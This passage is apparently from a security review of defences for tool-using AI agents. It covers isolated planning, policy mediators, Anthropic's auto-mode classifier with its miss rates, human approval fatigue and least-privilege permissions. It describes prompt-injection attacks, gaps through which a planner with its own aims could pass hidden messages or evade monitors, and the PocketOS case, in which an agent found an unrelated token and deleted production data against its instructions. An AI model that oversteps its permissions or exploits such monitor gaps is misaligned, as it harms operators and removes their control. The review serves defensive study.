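Except in its hidden-tools mode, SPA shows the planner the descriptions of the installed tools, so a malicious description can affect even a plan made before the system reads any other untrusted data. *Think Twice Before You Act* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that use the description of a minor tool to make the agent misuse a sensitive one, such as a payment tool. These attacks can work even if the agent never calls the minor tool.

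Tool-Guard defends against this with *isolated planning*. It sorts the tools into two lists and runs the planner twice for each step, once with each list. All the tools start on one list. When a proposed call looks unrelated to the task, or contains an account or address of unclear origin, Tool-Guard moves that tool to the other list and runs the planner again. A payment tool moved this way is still available, but the planner now considers it without seeing the tool description that may have prompted the payment.

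On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, Tool-Guard reduced the attack success rate from 10.3% to zero. When the attackers knew the defence and used an automated method to improve their descriptions, 2.1% of attacks succeeded. Tool-Guard used about 1.5 times as many tokens as an undefended agent and took about 3.7 times as long. Unlike ACE, it plans one step at a time and relies on a language model to recognise suspicious calls, so it offers no guarantee.

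### When the next step depends on the text

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require a change of plan along the way. An agent asked to pay a bill in a named file, for example, can predict that it will read the file and then send money. A defence that holds the agent to its first plan loses little on such tasks, so its AgentDojo results make it look better than it is.

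One benchmark has 60 tasks that can't be planned fully in advance, covering shopping, software projects and daily life. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, compared with about 3.5 in AgentDojo. Each includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page that tells the customer to log in first. Of the ten defences tested, almost all either let through too many attacks or blocked too much legitimate work. Agents completed far fewer tasks under defences that depend on an initial plan, including Google DeepMind's code-then-execute system CaMeL. Some filters that remove suspected injections brought completion close to zero because they couldn't distinguish the helpful instructions from the harmful ones.

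*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) argues that general-purpose agents have to be able to replan. Someone debugging a program can't list in advance which files and logs to open, and a missing software package can break a plan even when there is no attacker. In the proposed architecture, a model writes a plan and a policy that states what the agent may do. Another component reviews changes to either, and a third checks every action against the current policy.

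An attacker's text can now influence the new plan. Xiang and colleagues accept that a language model will have to judge some of the changes, but they would show it only short, structured descriptions and ask it narrow questions. They criticise Progent, an earlier defence, for passing raw tool output to the model that updates the agent's permissions, since an attacker can then target that model. Their position paper doesn't test the design. Choudhary and colleagues built a web agent that replans at every step without seeing the untrusted parts of a page, which is some evidence that a similar approach can work.

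*ActGuard* (2026) fixes even less in advance. Each time the agent chooses an action, it also predicts which tools it might need next. Software compares the next action with that prediction before the action runs. The agent makes the prediction before it sees the result of the current action, so an instruction in that result can't affect the prediction. An unexpected tool call isn't automatically refused, because the result may have given the agent a good reason to use a different tool.

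Structured messages can't settle every case. If an error report says that a package is missing, the agent needs the package's name, and an attacker may have supplied the name of a malicious one. Xiang and colleagues point out that people can be fooled this way too when they follow troubleshooting advice from the internet. They think such cases may need a person's judgement or a company rule, such as a list of approved packages.

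A request to find an email from the boss and do whatever it says conflicts with the principle itself, because the user wants the email to trigger actions. The agent can comply only if the user or operator decides to trust the boss's messages as much as the user's own. Anyone who can send mail from the boss's account can then instruct the agent as if they were the user.

### The planner still holds the tools

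These designs protect the planner from outsiders but don't protect against the planner itself, which in most of them still decides what every tool will do. Li, Mallick and colleagues call the abstract planner the most privileged and trusted component of ACE. Girrens and Wang explicitly exclude jailbreaks and alignment failures, in which a model pursues something other than what its operators want. SPA's executor can't add, remove or reorder steps, which is useful against an attacker but also means that it carries out a bad plan as written. Writing the plan in advance therefore doesn't end a planner's direct control unless some check can block the plan.

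The flow checks do constrain the planner to some extent. ACE's privacy rules apply to any program the planner writes, so one that emails bank details to an uncleared app fails the check whether the planner wrote it by mistake or on purpose. Similarly, the container around ACE's plan is there mainly to contain faulty code, such as a program that tries to overwrite system files.

The integrity rules protect much less against errors or misuse by the planner. SPA gives any value the planner writes directly into a plan the same label as the user's request, because the planner has seen only trusted material. If the planner miscopies an account number from the request, the wrong number counts as trusted. The same is true if a planner with aims of its own writes in an account the user never mentioned. The check that rejects a genuine invoice from outside would let both payments through.

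SPA's memory also gives such a planner a way to leave itself messages. The planner writes the descriptions of stored items, and later planners read them as trusted information. Outsiders can't exploit this as long as the planner hasn't seen their text. But a planner with its own aims could use a description to tell a later one how to continue a scheme, and the flow checker examines only the stored values and their labels, not the descriptions.

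## Checking each action before it runs

A mediator that checks each call just before it runs can block a bad step even if the planner put it in a fixed plan. It also works for agents that have no fixed plan, because it has to check only the next call.

### One payment call

Suppose an employee tells a company's accounts agent to pay this week's invoice from a supplier called Acme. The agent reads the invoice and proposes `send_money(recipient="Acme", account="4471", amount=1840, invoice="207")`. So far this is only text, a tool name with four arguments. The mediator compares it with the company's policy, which in this invented example has three rules:

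- Money may go only to accounts on the supplier list.
- A manager must approve any payment above €5,000.
- The first payment to a new supplier goes out the next working day, not immediately.

Account 4471 is on the list, the company has paid Acme before, and the amount is below the limit, so the mediator passes the call to the bank unchanged. It would refuse the call if one digit of the account number were wrong, and it would refer a payment of €18,400 to the manager. If the supplier were on the list but new, it would change the call to a later payment date so that someone had time to cancel.

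The mediator must look up the supplier list and payment history itself to stay independent of the planner. Fixed rules in ordinary code, a second model or a person can do the comparison.

### Fixed rules

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a language for such rules. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it under certain conditions, and gives a fallback for blocked calls. The conditions can compare numbers, look for a value in a list or match text against a pattern. Two of the payment rules would look roughly like this:

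- `forbid send_money when amount > 5000, fallback: ask the user`
- `allow send_money when account in supplier_accounts`

Progent applies the forbid rules first, so it stops a payment of €18,400 to Acme even though the second rule would allow it. It blocks any call that no rule matches. The fallback can end the run, ask the user, or return an error message with the reason so the agent can try something else. The rule about new suppliers has no equivalent in Progent, which either passes a call unchanged or replaces it with the fallback.

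Different tasks need different permissions, and nobody can write rules by hand for every request. Progent therefore has a language model write a policy from the user's request and update it as the agent works. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email. The first policy allows the agent only to search for that email. The list includes sending the user a summary of recent emails over the messaging service Slack, so the model proposes adding permission to read email and post to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model limits the Slack permission to messages sent to that name. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. The agent tries to obey, but no rule allows it to send email, so Progent blocks the call.

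The planted instruction might also have persuaded the model to add a rule for sending email. To guard against this, Progent compares every new policy with the old one. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of calls that policy *P* allows. A new policy *P*′ is a narrowing if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

and Progent applies it immediately. Anything else is an expansion and needs approval. An SMT solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together, looks for a call that *P*′ allows and *P* doesn't. The agent's permissions can therefore only shrink until an approver agrees to extend them. In tests on AgentDojo, 6% of the updates were expansions.

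With GPT-4o as both agent and policy writer, Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, and on Agent Security Bench from 70.3% to 3.9%, with no noticeable drop in completed tasks. A policy written from the user's request and never updated was enough to cut the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%. The AgentDojo rate fell to zero when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion of it.

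Shi and colleagues measured the 1.0% with the approver set to accept every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The solver's comparison can't have blocked anything in that setting, so the result mainly measures how well GPT-4o writes policies while reading an attacker's text. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) shares Xiang and colleagues' concern about relying on that model, and adds that people make mistakes when they write the policies by hand.

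Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKernel*, propose an operating system for agents that has a similar layer of rules. It checks commands, file paths and web domains, and compares the tool's declared needs with the agent's permissions. When several people set permissions, the system allows only what they all allow:

*S*(effective) = *S*(developer) ∩ *S*(operator) ∩ *S*(context).

A permissive setting can't override a stricter one. If the developer allows payments and refunds, the company allows only payments, and the current task involves only Acme, the agent can pay Acme and do nothing else.

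Rules like these take less than a millisecond per call, according to Zou and colleagues, and give the same answer every time. They can check any condition that someone has written for a call, but not whether a permitted call is a good idea. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the task's permissions, such as a product page that persuades a shopping agent to choose the attacker's product over equally valid ones. Most of Progent's failures on Agent Security Bench involved an attacker's tool with a name and description very similar to those of a legitimate tool. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have told the tools apart without knowing which ones to trust.

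### KAIJU

Progent can sit between an existing agent and its tools. *KAIJU* (Guerin and Guerin, 2026) changes more of the agent by moving execution out of the language model and into ordinary software called an executive kernel. The model writes a graph of tool calls that shows which calls need the results of others. The kernel then runs independent calls in parallel, passes results along and handles failures. Between batches of calls, a model reviews the results and can add more calls to the graph.

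Every call goes through a gate, which compares four things that the planning model doesn't set:

- **Scope** is the list of tools the agent may use, set by the operator's policy. It can also include a ceiling for each tool.
- **Intent** is the highest level of impact allowed for the current task, set by whoever or whatever started it. Level 0 means observe, 1 means operate and 2 is an explicit override.
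- **Impact** is the level of the proposed call, set by the tool's author. Reading is 0, writing 1 and deleting 2, and one tool can have different levels for different arguments.
- **Clearance** is a yes or no from an outside server that knows the particular resource, such as a server that holds a drone's permitted airspace. If the server doesn't answer, the gate refuses.

For a tool *t* with arguments *p* and a user *u*, the call runs only if

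*t* ∈ *S*, *I*(*t*, *p*) ≤ min(σ, *c*) and *C*(*t*, *p*, *u*) = allow,

where *S* is the scope, *I* the impact, σ the intent level, *c* the tool's own ceiling and *C* the clearance. If a nightly timer starts the accounts agent at level 0, the agent can read invoices but can't pay them. When an employee starts it at level 1, it can propose the payment to Acme, and the accounts server decides whether this employee may pay that supplier.

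"Intent" is a confusing name for this number because the gate doesn't compare the payment with what the employee wanted. Paying the wrong supplier has the same impact level as paying the right one. The levels are also coarse. In the paper's example, a user at level 1 asks the agent to delete a test file. Deletion is level 2, so the gate blocks what the user requested. Raising the level to 2 would allow this deletion and any others that the scope and the clearance server permit.

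KAIJU also hides the reason for a refusal by reporting only that the call failed, so the model can't work out the policy from the error messages. This is useful if an attacker has manipulated the model. But a planner that hasn't been manipulated also gets no indication that it should request permission, and the part of the kernel that repairs failures may waste time on alternatives that the gate also refuses.

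Guerin and Guerin measured KAIJU's speed and task completion but did not test it against attacks. On ten computational questions about astronomy, KAIJU's fastest mode took 25.2 seconds on average and completed all ten, while a step-by-step agent took 43.7 seconds and completed eight. On ten simple questions, the same mode was slightly slower than the agent, at 3.9 seconds compared with 3.6. On 127 questions from GAIA, a test of research and tool use, a different KAIJU mode answered 20 correctly (15.7%) and the step-by-step agent answered 16 (12.6%).

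Both kinds of agent ran behind the same gate, so these differences come from the way KAIJU schedules its calls. They don't show whether the gate stops bad actions. Guerin and Guerin put the gate's overhead at less than a millisecond. That is plausible for a few comparisons, but it leaves out any delay from a slow clearance server. They also acknowledge that KAIJU estimates the impact of general-purpose tools, such as a command line, by matching patterns in the command, and that nobody has formally verified the gate.

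### A second model as judge

If the employee had written "pay the printer people", no simple rule could determine whether Acme was the right recipient. A language model with information about what Acme sells could make a good guess. In AgentKernel, the rules pass ambiguous or high-impact calls to a validator, a small language model that checks whether the action fits the user's stated goal. The validator can also request confirmation from a person.

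Zou and colleagues' design gives a reason to use a model sparingly, but they haven't measured how well the design works or how accurate the model is. They write that nobody has yet established how well the validator withstands attacks, and they ask whether better rules and limits at the operating-system level could replace it.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for a similar check. Claude Code is a coding agent that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. In auto mode, it can read files and edit those inside the project without this check. Most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a second language model that decides whether to block each one.

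The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because a plausible excuse might mislead the classifier. It also removes the tools' outputs because they may contain planted instructions. In tests, including both made the classifier worse at catching agents that went further than the user had asked. But without the outputs, if an agent cancels job `abc123`, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found that name in a search or made it up.

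The check has two stages. A fast filter answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. The model reasons about the action at length and decides again only if the filter flags it.

| Stage | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

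The second stage reduces wrong refusals from about 850 to 40 in 10,000 calls, but it more than doubles the share of overeager actions that get through, to 17%. That is about nine actions, so the true rate could be quite different. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, it treated "Clean up the PR" (a proposed change to shared code) as permission to overwrite the project's history.

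A model takes longer than a rule to check an action. Anthropic doesn't report how long its checks take, but its first filter outputs only a single word, so it is probably much faster than the reviewers in Wang and colleagues' server-maintenance experiment.

Giving the classifier more information seems to help. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of coding agents' work. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository was public, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) also reports an outside test in which none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. This test provides little evidence about the classifier, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded even with the checks off.

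### What people approve

Until auto mode was introduced, Claude Code showed its user a proposed command or file change, which the user could accept or refuse before it went ahead. A person approving the Acme payment would likewise see a name, an account number, an amount and an invoice number. All four could look normal to someone who hadn't opened the invoice.

Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and in August 2026 it reported 97%. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the rate alone doesn't show that people had stopped reading the prompts. But a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

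An experiment with 1,053 paid testers is stronger evidence of inattention. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

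The testers also added little to the classifier. They refused only 6 of the 116 commands it missed, so using both would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943.

These figures are Anthropic's own, published to explain a change to its product. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose files were at risk. They also knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful. I would not use 13.6% as an estimate for an accountant approving real payments. The decline over a session probably applies more widely, since it comes from comparing testers under the same conditions.

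Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for several subscription plans in August 2026. By November, interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). For ordinary coding, a second model now does most of what the approver used to do.

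### Asking people less often

One answer to fatigue is to send people only the rare and irreversible actions. In the payment example, the manager would be asked about the €18,400 payment but not the hundred routine ones before it. The decline from 17% to 5% supports this, as does another of Anthropic's findings, that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval but only 3% of individual actions. People do object when they get a whole decision to consider, although many of those rejections may reflect a preference for a different approach rather than a danger the user noticed.

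Reducing the number of prompts isn't enough, because the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in the session. Approvers also need information that helps them recognize a bad action. For the Acme payment, the screen could show the invoice beside the proposed transfer and warn the approver if the account number had changed since the last payment. For work on files, *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system that bases approval on a command's consequences. If the approver blocks a command, the system can undo it and then give the agent the reason. A bank transfer can't be tried out in this way.

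The system also needs a way to identify rare, irreversible actions. A fixed list is safest when the actions are easy to name, such as payments above a limit. If a classifier identifies them instead, nobody reviews the ones it misses. Asking a person to review flagged actions can also be worse than refusing them outright. If the classifier flagged 89% of dangerous commands and people stopped only 17% of those, about 15% would be stopped in total, compared with 89% if every flagged command were refused. People would probably read a rare warning more carefully than a routine prompt, but the experiment didn't test how much more carefully.

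Auto mode mostly avoids this problem by refusing actions. The agent gets the reason for the refusal and looks for a safer way to do the task. The user takes over approvals after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session.

*Hedwig* (2026) reduces the number of questions by learning from the user's answers. In its tests, a simulated user who approved 95% of requests got fewer questions, and the system skipped its check on low-risk plans. The agent still had to stop for approval when certain warning signs appeared, such as changes to security-sensitive files. A high approval rate may mean that the agent is reliable or that the user is tired, and the system can't tell which from the rate alone. If the user is tired, a system like this treats careless approvals as permission to skip later checks, so the fixed list of warning signs matters more than anything the system has learned.

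Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. It says auto mode is an improvement for people who would otherwise skip the checks, but arguably worse for those who read every action carefully.

### A payment that satisfies every rule

Suppose the accounts agent opens the wrong file and proposes to pay last month's Acme invoice, which the company has already paid. The account is on the supplier list, and the amount is again €1,840. Progent's two rules allow the payment. KAIJU's gate allows it too, because the payment tool is in scope, the impact is within the employee's level, and the employee may pay Acme. AgentKernel's rules don't obviously require sending it to the validator. Zou and colleagues treat a poor decision that complies with the policy as a reliability problem, which their security model doesn't cover.

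The request and the call show only that an employee asked for an Acme invoice to be paid and that an agent is paying one. A second model that receives nothing else can't detect that invoice 198 is last month's, and neither can a person with the same information.

The table compares this payment with three other bad ones. I based the judgements on how the mediators work and have not tested them. The model has the employee's message and the call, while the person also has the invoice and payment history and takes the time to read them.

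| Proposed payment | Source of the bad action | Fixed rules | Second model | Attentive person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €18,400 to Acme | The planner added a zero | Send it to a manager | Can't tell, as the request gives no amount | Can notice the wrong amount |
| €1,840 to a stranger's account | Planted text changed the account number | Refuse it | May object that the user never gave this account | Can notice the new account |
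| €1,840 to Acme for an old invoice | The planner opened the wrong file | Allow it | Can't tell which invoice is this week's | Can notice the earlier payment |
| €1,840 to another listed supplier | The planner favours that supplier for reasons of its own | Allow it | Likely to refuse, as the user named Acme | Can notice the wrong supplier |

A company should add a rule that blocks a second payment of the same invoice. That rule needs the payment history, because nothing in the call shows that the invoice has already been paid. Catching a payment for goods that never arrived requires the warehouse's records instead. Each rule stops one kind of mistake, but someone has to think of the rule, often after the mistake has happened.

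Rules tied to the task would also have stopped the last payment in the table. If Progent's model had written a policy from the employee's request, it would probably have allowed payments only to Acme. Such a policy protects against a planner with aims of its own only if a different model writes it or a person reads it.

There is little evidence about how well any of these mediators would handle such a planner. Anthropic tuned its classifier to catch honest mistakes and agents that go too far in trying to help, and says it doesn't currently see models pursuing their own goals in practice. Apollo's artificial attacks are the nearest test, since Anthropic describes them as more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. The classifier still missed 7% of them after the improvements.

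## Capability bounding

Some bad actions get past every check, as the second payment of an old Acme invoice did. *Capability bounding* limits the damage such an action can do once it runs. It doesn't make the model itself less able. The limits hold whatever the planner proposes and whatever a checker or a tired manager approves. For the accounts agent, they could take these forms:

- A *scoped credential* gives permission for only some operations or some data. The agent's key to the bank lets it make payments but not add suppliers.
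- A *step-scoped tool* is available during one step of a task. While the agent adds up invoices, it has no payment tool.
- A *budget* caps a total, such as €10,000 of payments a day, and a *rate limit* caps the number of actions in a given time.
- *Separate test and production systems* keep experiments away from the data that the business runs on.
- *Delayed or reversible actions* leave time to undo a mistake, as when a deleted file stays in a bin for a month.

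### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies and keeps its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company. An AI agent deleted that data on 24 April 2026, the date given on the AI Incident Database's *Jer Crane* page. The next day, Crane, the company's founder, published a detailed account titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

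The agent ran in Cursor, a program for writing code with AI, and used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in the *staging environment*, a copy of the system for trying out changes. Some login details there didn't match, and the agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a *volume*, Railway's unit of storage. It searched for a token that would let it do so and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also worked for everything else in his Railway account. The agent sent one command, and Railway's software deleted the volume in nine seconds without asking for confirmation. This was the production volume, which held the live data and its backups.

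According to Crane, the agent had standing instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked. When he questioned it afterwards, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's explanation isn't reliable evidence of why it acted. But neither company's account suggests that an outsider manipulated the agent or that it had aims of its own, so a mistake is the most likely cause.

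PocketOS has all its data again, according to Railway, so earlier reports of lost data are out of date. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane, the founder, announced the data's return on Sunday. Crane said that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had restored it within 30 minutes of learning about the problem, and Cooper confirmed this. On Saturday, Crane had written that he had restored a three-month-old backup and that all later reservations and sign-ups were gone. Techzine also reported that the company could not fully recover the last few months of data.

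Apparently, therefore, no data was permanently lost, but the outage still did harm. The rental companies had no record of the people who arrived to collect cars on Saturday morning. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

### Which limits would have helped

Crane blamed Railway's tokens, which he said nobody could restrict by operation, environment or resource. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab disputes part of this in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He says customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, and third-party apps could get finer permissions through OAuth, a standard that lets an app act for a user without knowing the user's password. He concedes that the token creation process didn't make the choices obvious, and that the easiest route gave the most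 access.

So Crane seems to have been wrong about environments, but he may have been right that an ordinary token couldn't be restricted to domain operations. A token for managing domains probably has to work in production, where customers use those domains. Even if Crane had limited the token to the production environment, it could still have deleted the production volume.

| Limit | Situation in April 2026 | Likely effect on the deletion |
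|---|---|---|
| Token for domain operations only | Apparently not available for ordinary tokens | Prevents it |
| Token for one environment | Available, but this token covered the whole account | Prevents it if the token excludes production |
| Token that soon expires | This one was long-lived | Prevents it if the token expires before the agent finds it |
| Staging workspace without production credentials | The agent could read the file with the token | Prevents it |
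| Rate limit or spending cap | No rate limit, according to Crane | None, as one free call did the damage |
| Delayed deletion | In Railway's dashboard, but not for commands sent by software | Allows a quick recovery |
| Backups that the token can't delete | Railway had them, but Crane didn't know | Allowed a full recovery, after more than a day |

PocketOS could have set up a separate staging workspace without any change by Railway. An agent in a sandbox with only the staging files would not have found the token, however powerful it was. This also doesn't require anyone to know what each token can do, which Crane didn't know.

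A recovery route is of little use to someone who doesn't know about it. Railway warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Abdelwahab explains that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, and that the deletion had made the customer's ordinary backups look unavailable in the dashboard. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover anything, though the recovery itself took half an hour.

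### Railway's 48-hour delay

Railway already gave users 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made in its dashboard, but deletions sent by software took effect immediately. PocketOS wasn't the only customer to discover this after a deletion. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, another customer asks for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, and an employee explains that the window doesn't cover deletions sent by software.

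Railway's *Changelog #0288*, dated 1 May 2026, announced that Railway now uses a *soft delete* for volumes, which keeps the data in place until a set period ends. According to a support reply in *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, Railway freezes the volume and emails the workspace's administrators a restoration link that they can use to cancel the deletion.

With this in place, PocketOS would still have gone offline, but Crane could have restored the volume himself within minutes. He noticed the loss immediately because his customers' software stopped working. But a less visible deletion on a Friday afternoon would become permanent on Sunday afternoon, perhaps before anyone was back at work.

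The delay also covers only one way of destroying data. In *Production Data Loss*, forum user muckenhammer-create reported replacing a volume by accident and was told that the 48-hour delay applies to deleted volumes but not to wiped ones. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another user, docrocket-mad, lost data through a database command, which removes the contents but not the volume. A planner that errs will use one of these routes only by chance, but an attacker, or a planner working to destroy the data, can deliberately choose a route that has no delay.

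### Tools for one step only

The guide by Del Rosario and colleagues shows how to give an agent a calculator during one step and an email tool only during the next. In their version for LangGraph, a library for building agents, the planner describes each step and names the one tool it needs. The executor then creates a temporary agent for that step with only that tool. If planted text causes the model to try sending an email during the calculation, the attempt fails because the temporary agent has no email tool, and no checker has to recognise the attempt.

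CrewAI, another such library, lets a developer set a list of tools for an agent and a shorter list for each task. A finance agent might have tools for looking up market data and making trades, while its research task lists only the lookup tool. The task's list overrides the agent's, but if the developer forgets to write one, the task gets all the agent's tools, so the default is not fail-safe.

During its step, an agent can still use a step-scoped tool in any way the tool allows. For example, it can email anyone once the email step begins. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, criticises common agent libraries for confusing whether an agent has a tool with whether it may make a particular call. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) would apply least privilege to the tools an agent can see, the call it makes at each step, the arguments of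 that call, the data that comes back, and the authority it passes to other agents.

Step-scoping achieves very little for a command line, because that one tool can do almost everything. The PocketOS agent deleted the volume with a general command for sending web requests. A sandbox that could contact only the staging server would have blocked the request.

An agent can keep the information it got from a tool after losing access to that tool. Suppose an agent reads a customer file in step 2, loses access to the file, and sends an email in step 5. The email can still include the file's text if that text remains in the model's context. To prevent this, the executor has to start each step with a fresh context and pass on only what the step needs.

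### Limits attached to a role

In both libraries' designs, the planner or the developer decides which tool each step gets, so if a bad plan assigns the email tool to a step, the agent gets that tool. Del Rosario and colleagues propose roles as an upper limit on the tools an agent can use. An agent with the role `DataReader` could never use a tool that writes or sends, even if the plan included one. Companies have long managed their employees' access this way, and an auditor can check a few roles more easily than every task. According to the guide, CrewAI had no such feature yet.

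The guide also suggests that the planner assign the roles while it writes the plan, which weakens the limit considerably. A planner that mistakenly includes an email step may just as easily give that step a role that can send email, and a planner that has been manipulated or has its own aims would have a reason to do so. The roles protect against the planner only if the operator, or ordinary software following the operator's rules, assigns them.

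### MiniScope

Someone still has to work out which permissions a task needs. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) does this with information that services already publish. OAuth permissions are called *scopes*, and each scope allows a set of *methods*, the individual operations a service offers. MiniScope reads these sets from the documentation and arranges the scopes in a hierarchy. Scope A goes below scope B if B allows everything A allows.

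Scope names are a poor guide to this order. In Google Calendar, a scope called `events.readonly` allows fewer methods than `events.public.readonly`, although its name suggests the reverse. Also, 24 of Google Calendar's 37 methods can be reached by more than one path through the hierarchy, so choosing the narrowest scope for each call can give a poor result.

Suppose a plan has two calls. One scope covers the first call and two other methods, a second covers the second call and three others, and a third covers both calls and three others. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call gives the agent seven methods, while the third scope alone gives it five. MiniScope therefore solves the problem for the whole plan at once. For each scope *v*, let *x*ᵥ be 1 if the agent gets it and 0 if not. MiniScope minimises

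Σ cost(*v*) × *x*ᵥ

on condition that at least one chosen scope covers every call. The cost of a scope is the number of methods it allows, though a developer could use another measure.

In MiniScope, the agent starts with no permissions and submits a plan. MiniScope calculates the missing permission scopes and asks the user, who can deny them or allow them once, for the session, or always. The agent gets a session token that is useless on its own. Each call goes to a checker, which compares it with the permissions granted and only then attaches the user's real credential, which the agent never holds.

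In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a reply to an email about an event. The email contains a planted instruction to delete it after replying. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, so MiniScope has to ask for full access to the mailbox instead of permission to read and send. The user can then refuse. The calculation doesn't detect the attack, because it only finds the least authority needed for whatever plan it receives. If the user had already granted full access, nothing would have stopped the deletion.

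Zhu and colleagues also applied the calculation to the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services, and found six that requested more permissions than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector advertised only reading mail, which needed 32 methods, but its permissions covered 50, including methods for changing and deleting mail. Language models did worse than the calculation at choosing permissions. The best commercial models chose the minimum permissions for 70% to 83% of requests, and two open models did so for 20% to 34%.

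MiniScope added only 1% to 6% to the running time. The burden on users is harder to judge. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, users had to confirm between 18% and 60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were. That many prompts is a concern because the testers in Anthropic's experiment readily approved dangerous commands. The simulated requests were artificial, and the evaluation didn't measure how many attacks succeed.

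### Permissions wider than the task

MiniScope can only choose among the scopes that a service offers. The usual permission to send a Slack message, for example, lets the agent write to anyone in the workspace. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, found that in the permission tables of Microsoft and Google, there is often no single smallest permission for a task.

One such task is reading the description of a project in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service. Two scopes are each sufficient for it. `bigquery` allows 286 methods across 10 services, and `cloud-platform.read-only` allows 565 methods across 27 services. By Xu's automatic count, 144 of the methods in `bigquery` change something, compared with 61 in `cloud-platform.read-only`. A company would therefore choose `bigquery` if it feared leaks and `cloud-platform.read-only` if it feared damage. A calculation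 that counts methods, as MiniScope's does, would always select `bigquery` without showing this trade-off.

About 30% of the tasks that Xu constructed from Microsoft's table had no single smallest permission, compared with 3.2% of those from Google's. These figures describe only the tables, since Xu didn't observe what agents do. The alternative permissions for a task can differ greatly in how much they allow. For example, one permission for editing a message in Microsoft Teams allows 6 operations and another allows 265, but the 265 don't include all of the 6.

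Letting the agent choose its own permissions would be risky. When Xu asked six leading models to pick the permission with the least extra authority from a list, they nearly always avoided needlessly large ones. In 22.1% of cases, though, another option was at least as good as the model's choice on all four of Xu's measures and better on one. Agents do worse when not asked to be careful. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time.

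The service can solve the problem by adding a narrower permission. Until it does, a company can write a small program that holds the broad credential and gives the agent a single function, such as adding a domain. PocketOS could have done this even if Railway issued only tokens with full permissions.

### Credentials within the agent's reach

Such a program is useful only if the agent can't find another copy of the credential. A developer's computer tends to collect tokens in configuration files and old scripts, and a coding agent searches files as part of its normal work. Railway now recommends connecting agents through a server that has a fixed set of tools and issues short-lived tokens after the user logs in through a browser, so no token stays on the disk. An agent with a command line can still use any old token it finds, as the PocketOS agent did, so Abdelwahab's claim that this setup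 makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong.

The agent also acted under its user's identity, so Railway's software treated the deletion like a command from any of the customer's scripts. In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe*, Aaron Rose of the security company Check Point argues that an agent needs its own account, with its own permissions and records. A provider could then apply a stricter rule to agents, such as a longer delay before deletion, without slowing down everyone else.

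### Authority that builds up

Long tasks tend to need more permissions as they go on. Xu tested whether requesting them one step at a time leaves an agent with more than it needs. The 23,448 artificial tasks in the test each had two to eight steps and used a single Google service. An agent that took the narrowest permission at every step ended with the smallest set for the whole task in about 99% of cases. However, the agent still holds all these permissions at the end, including those it needed only for the first step.

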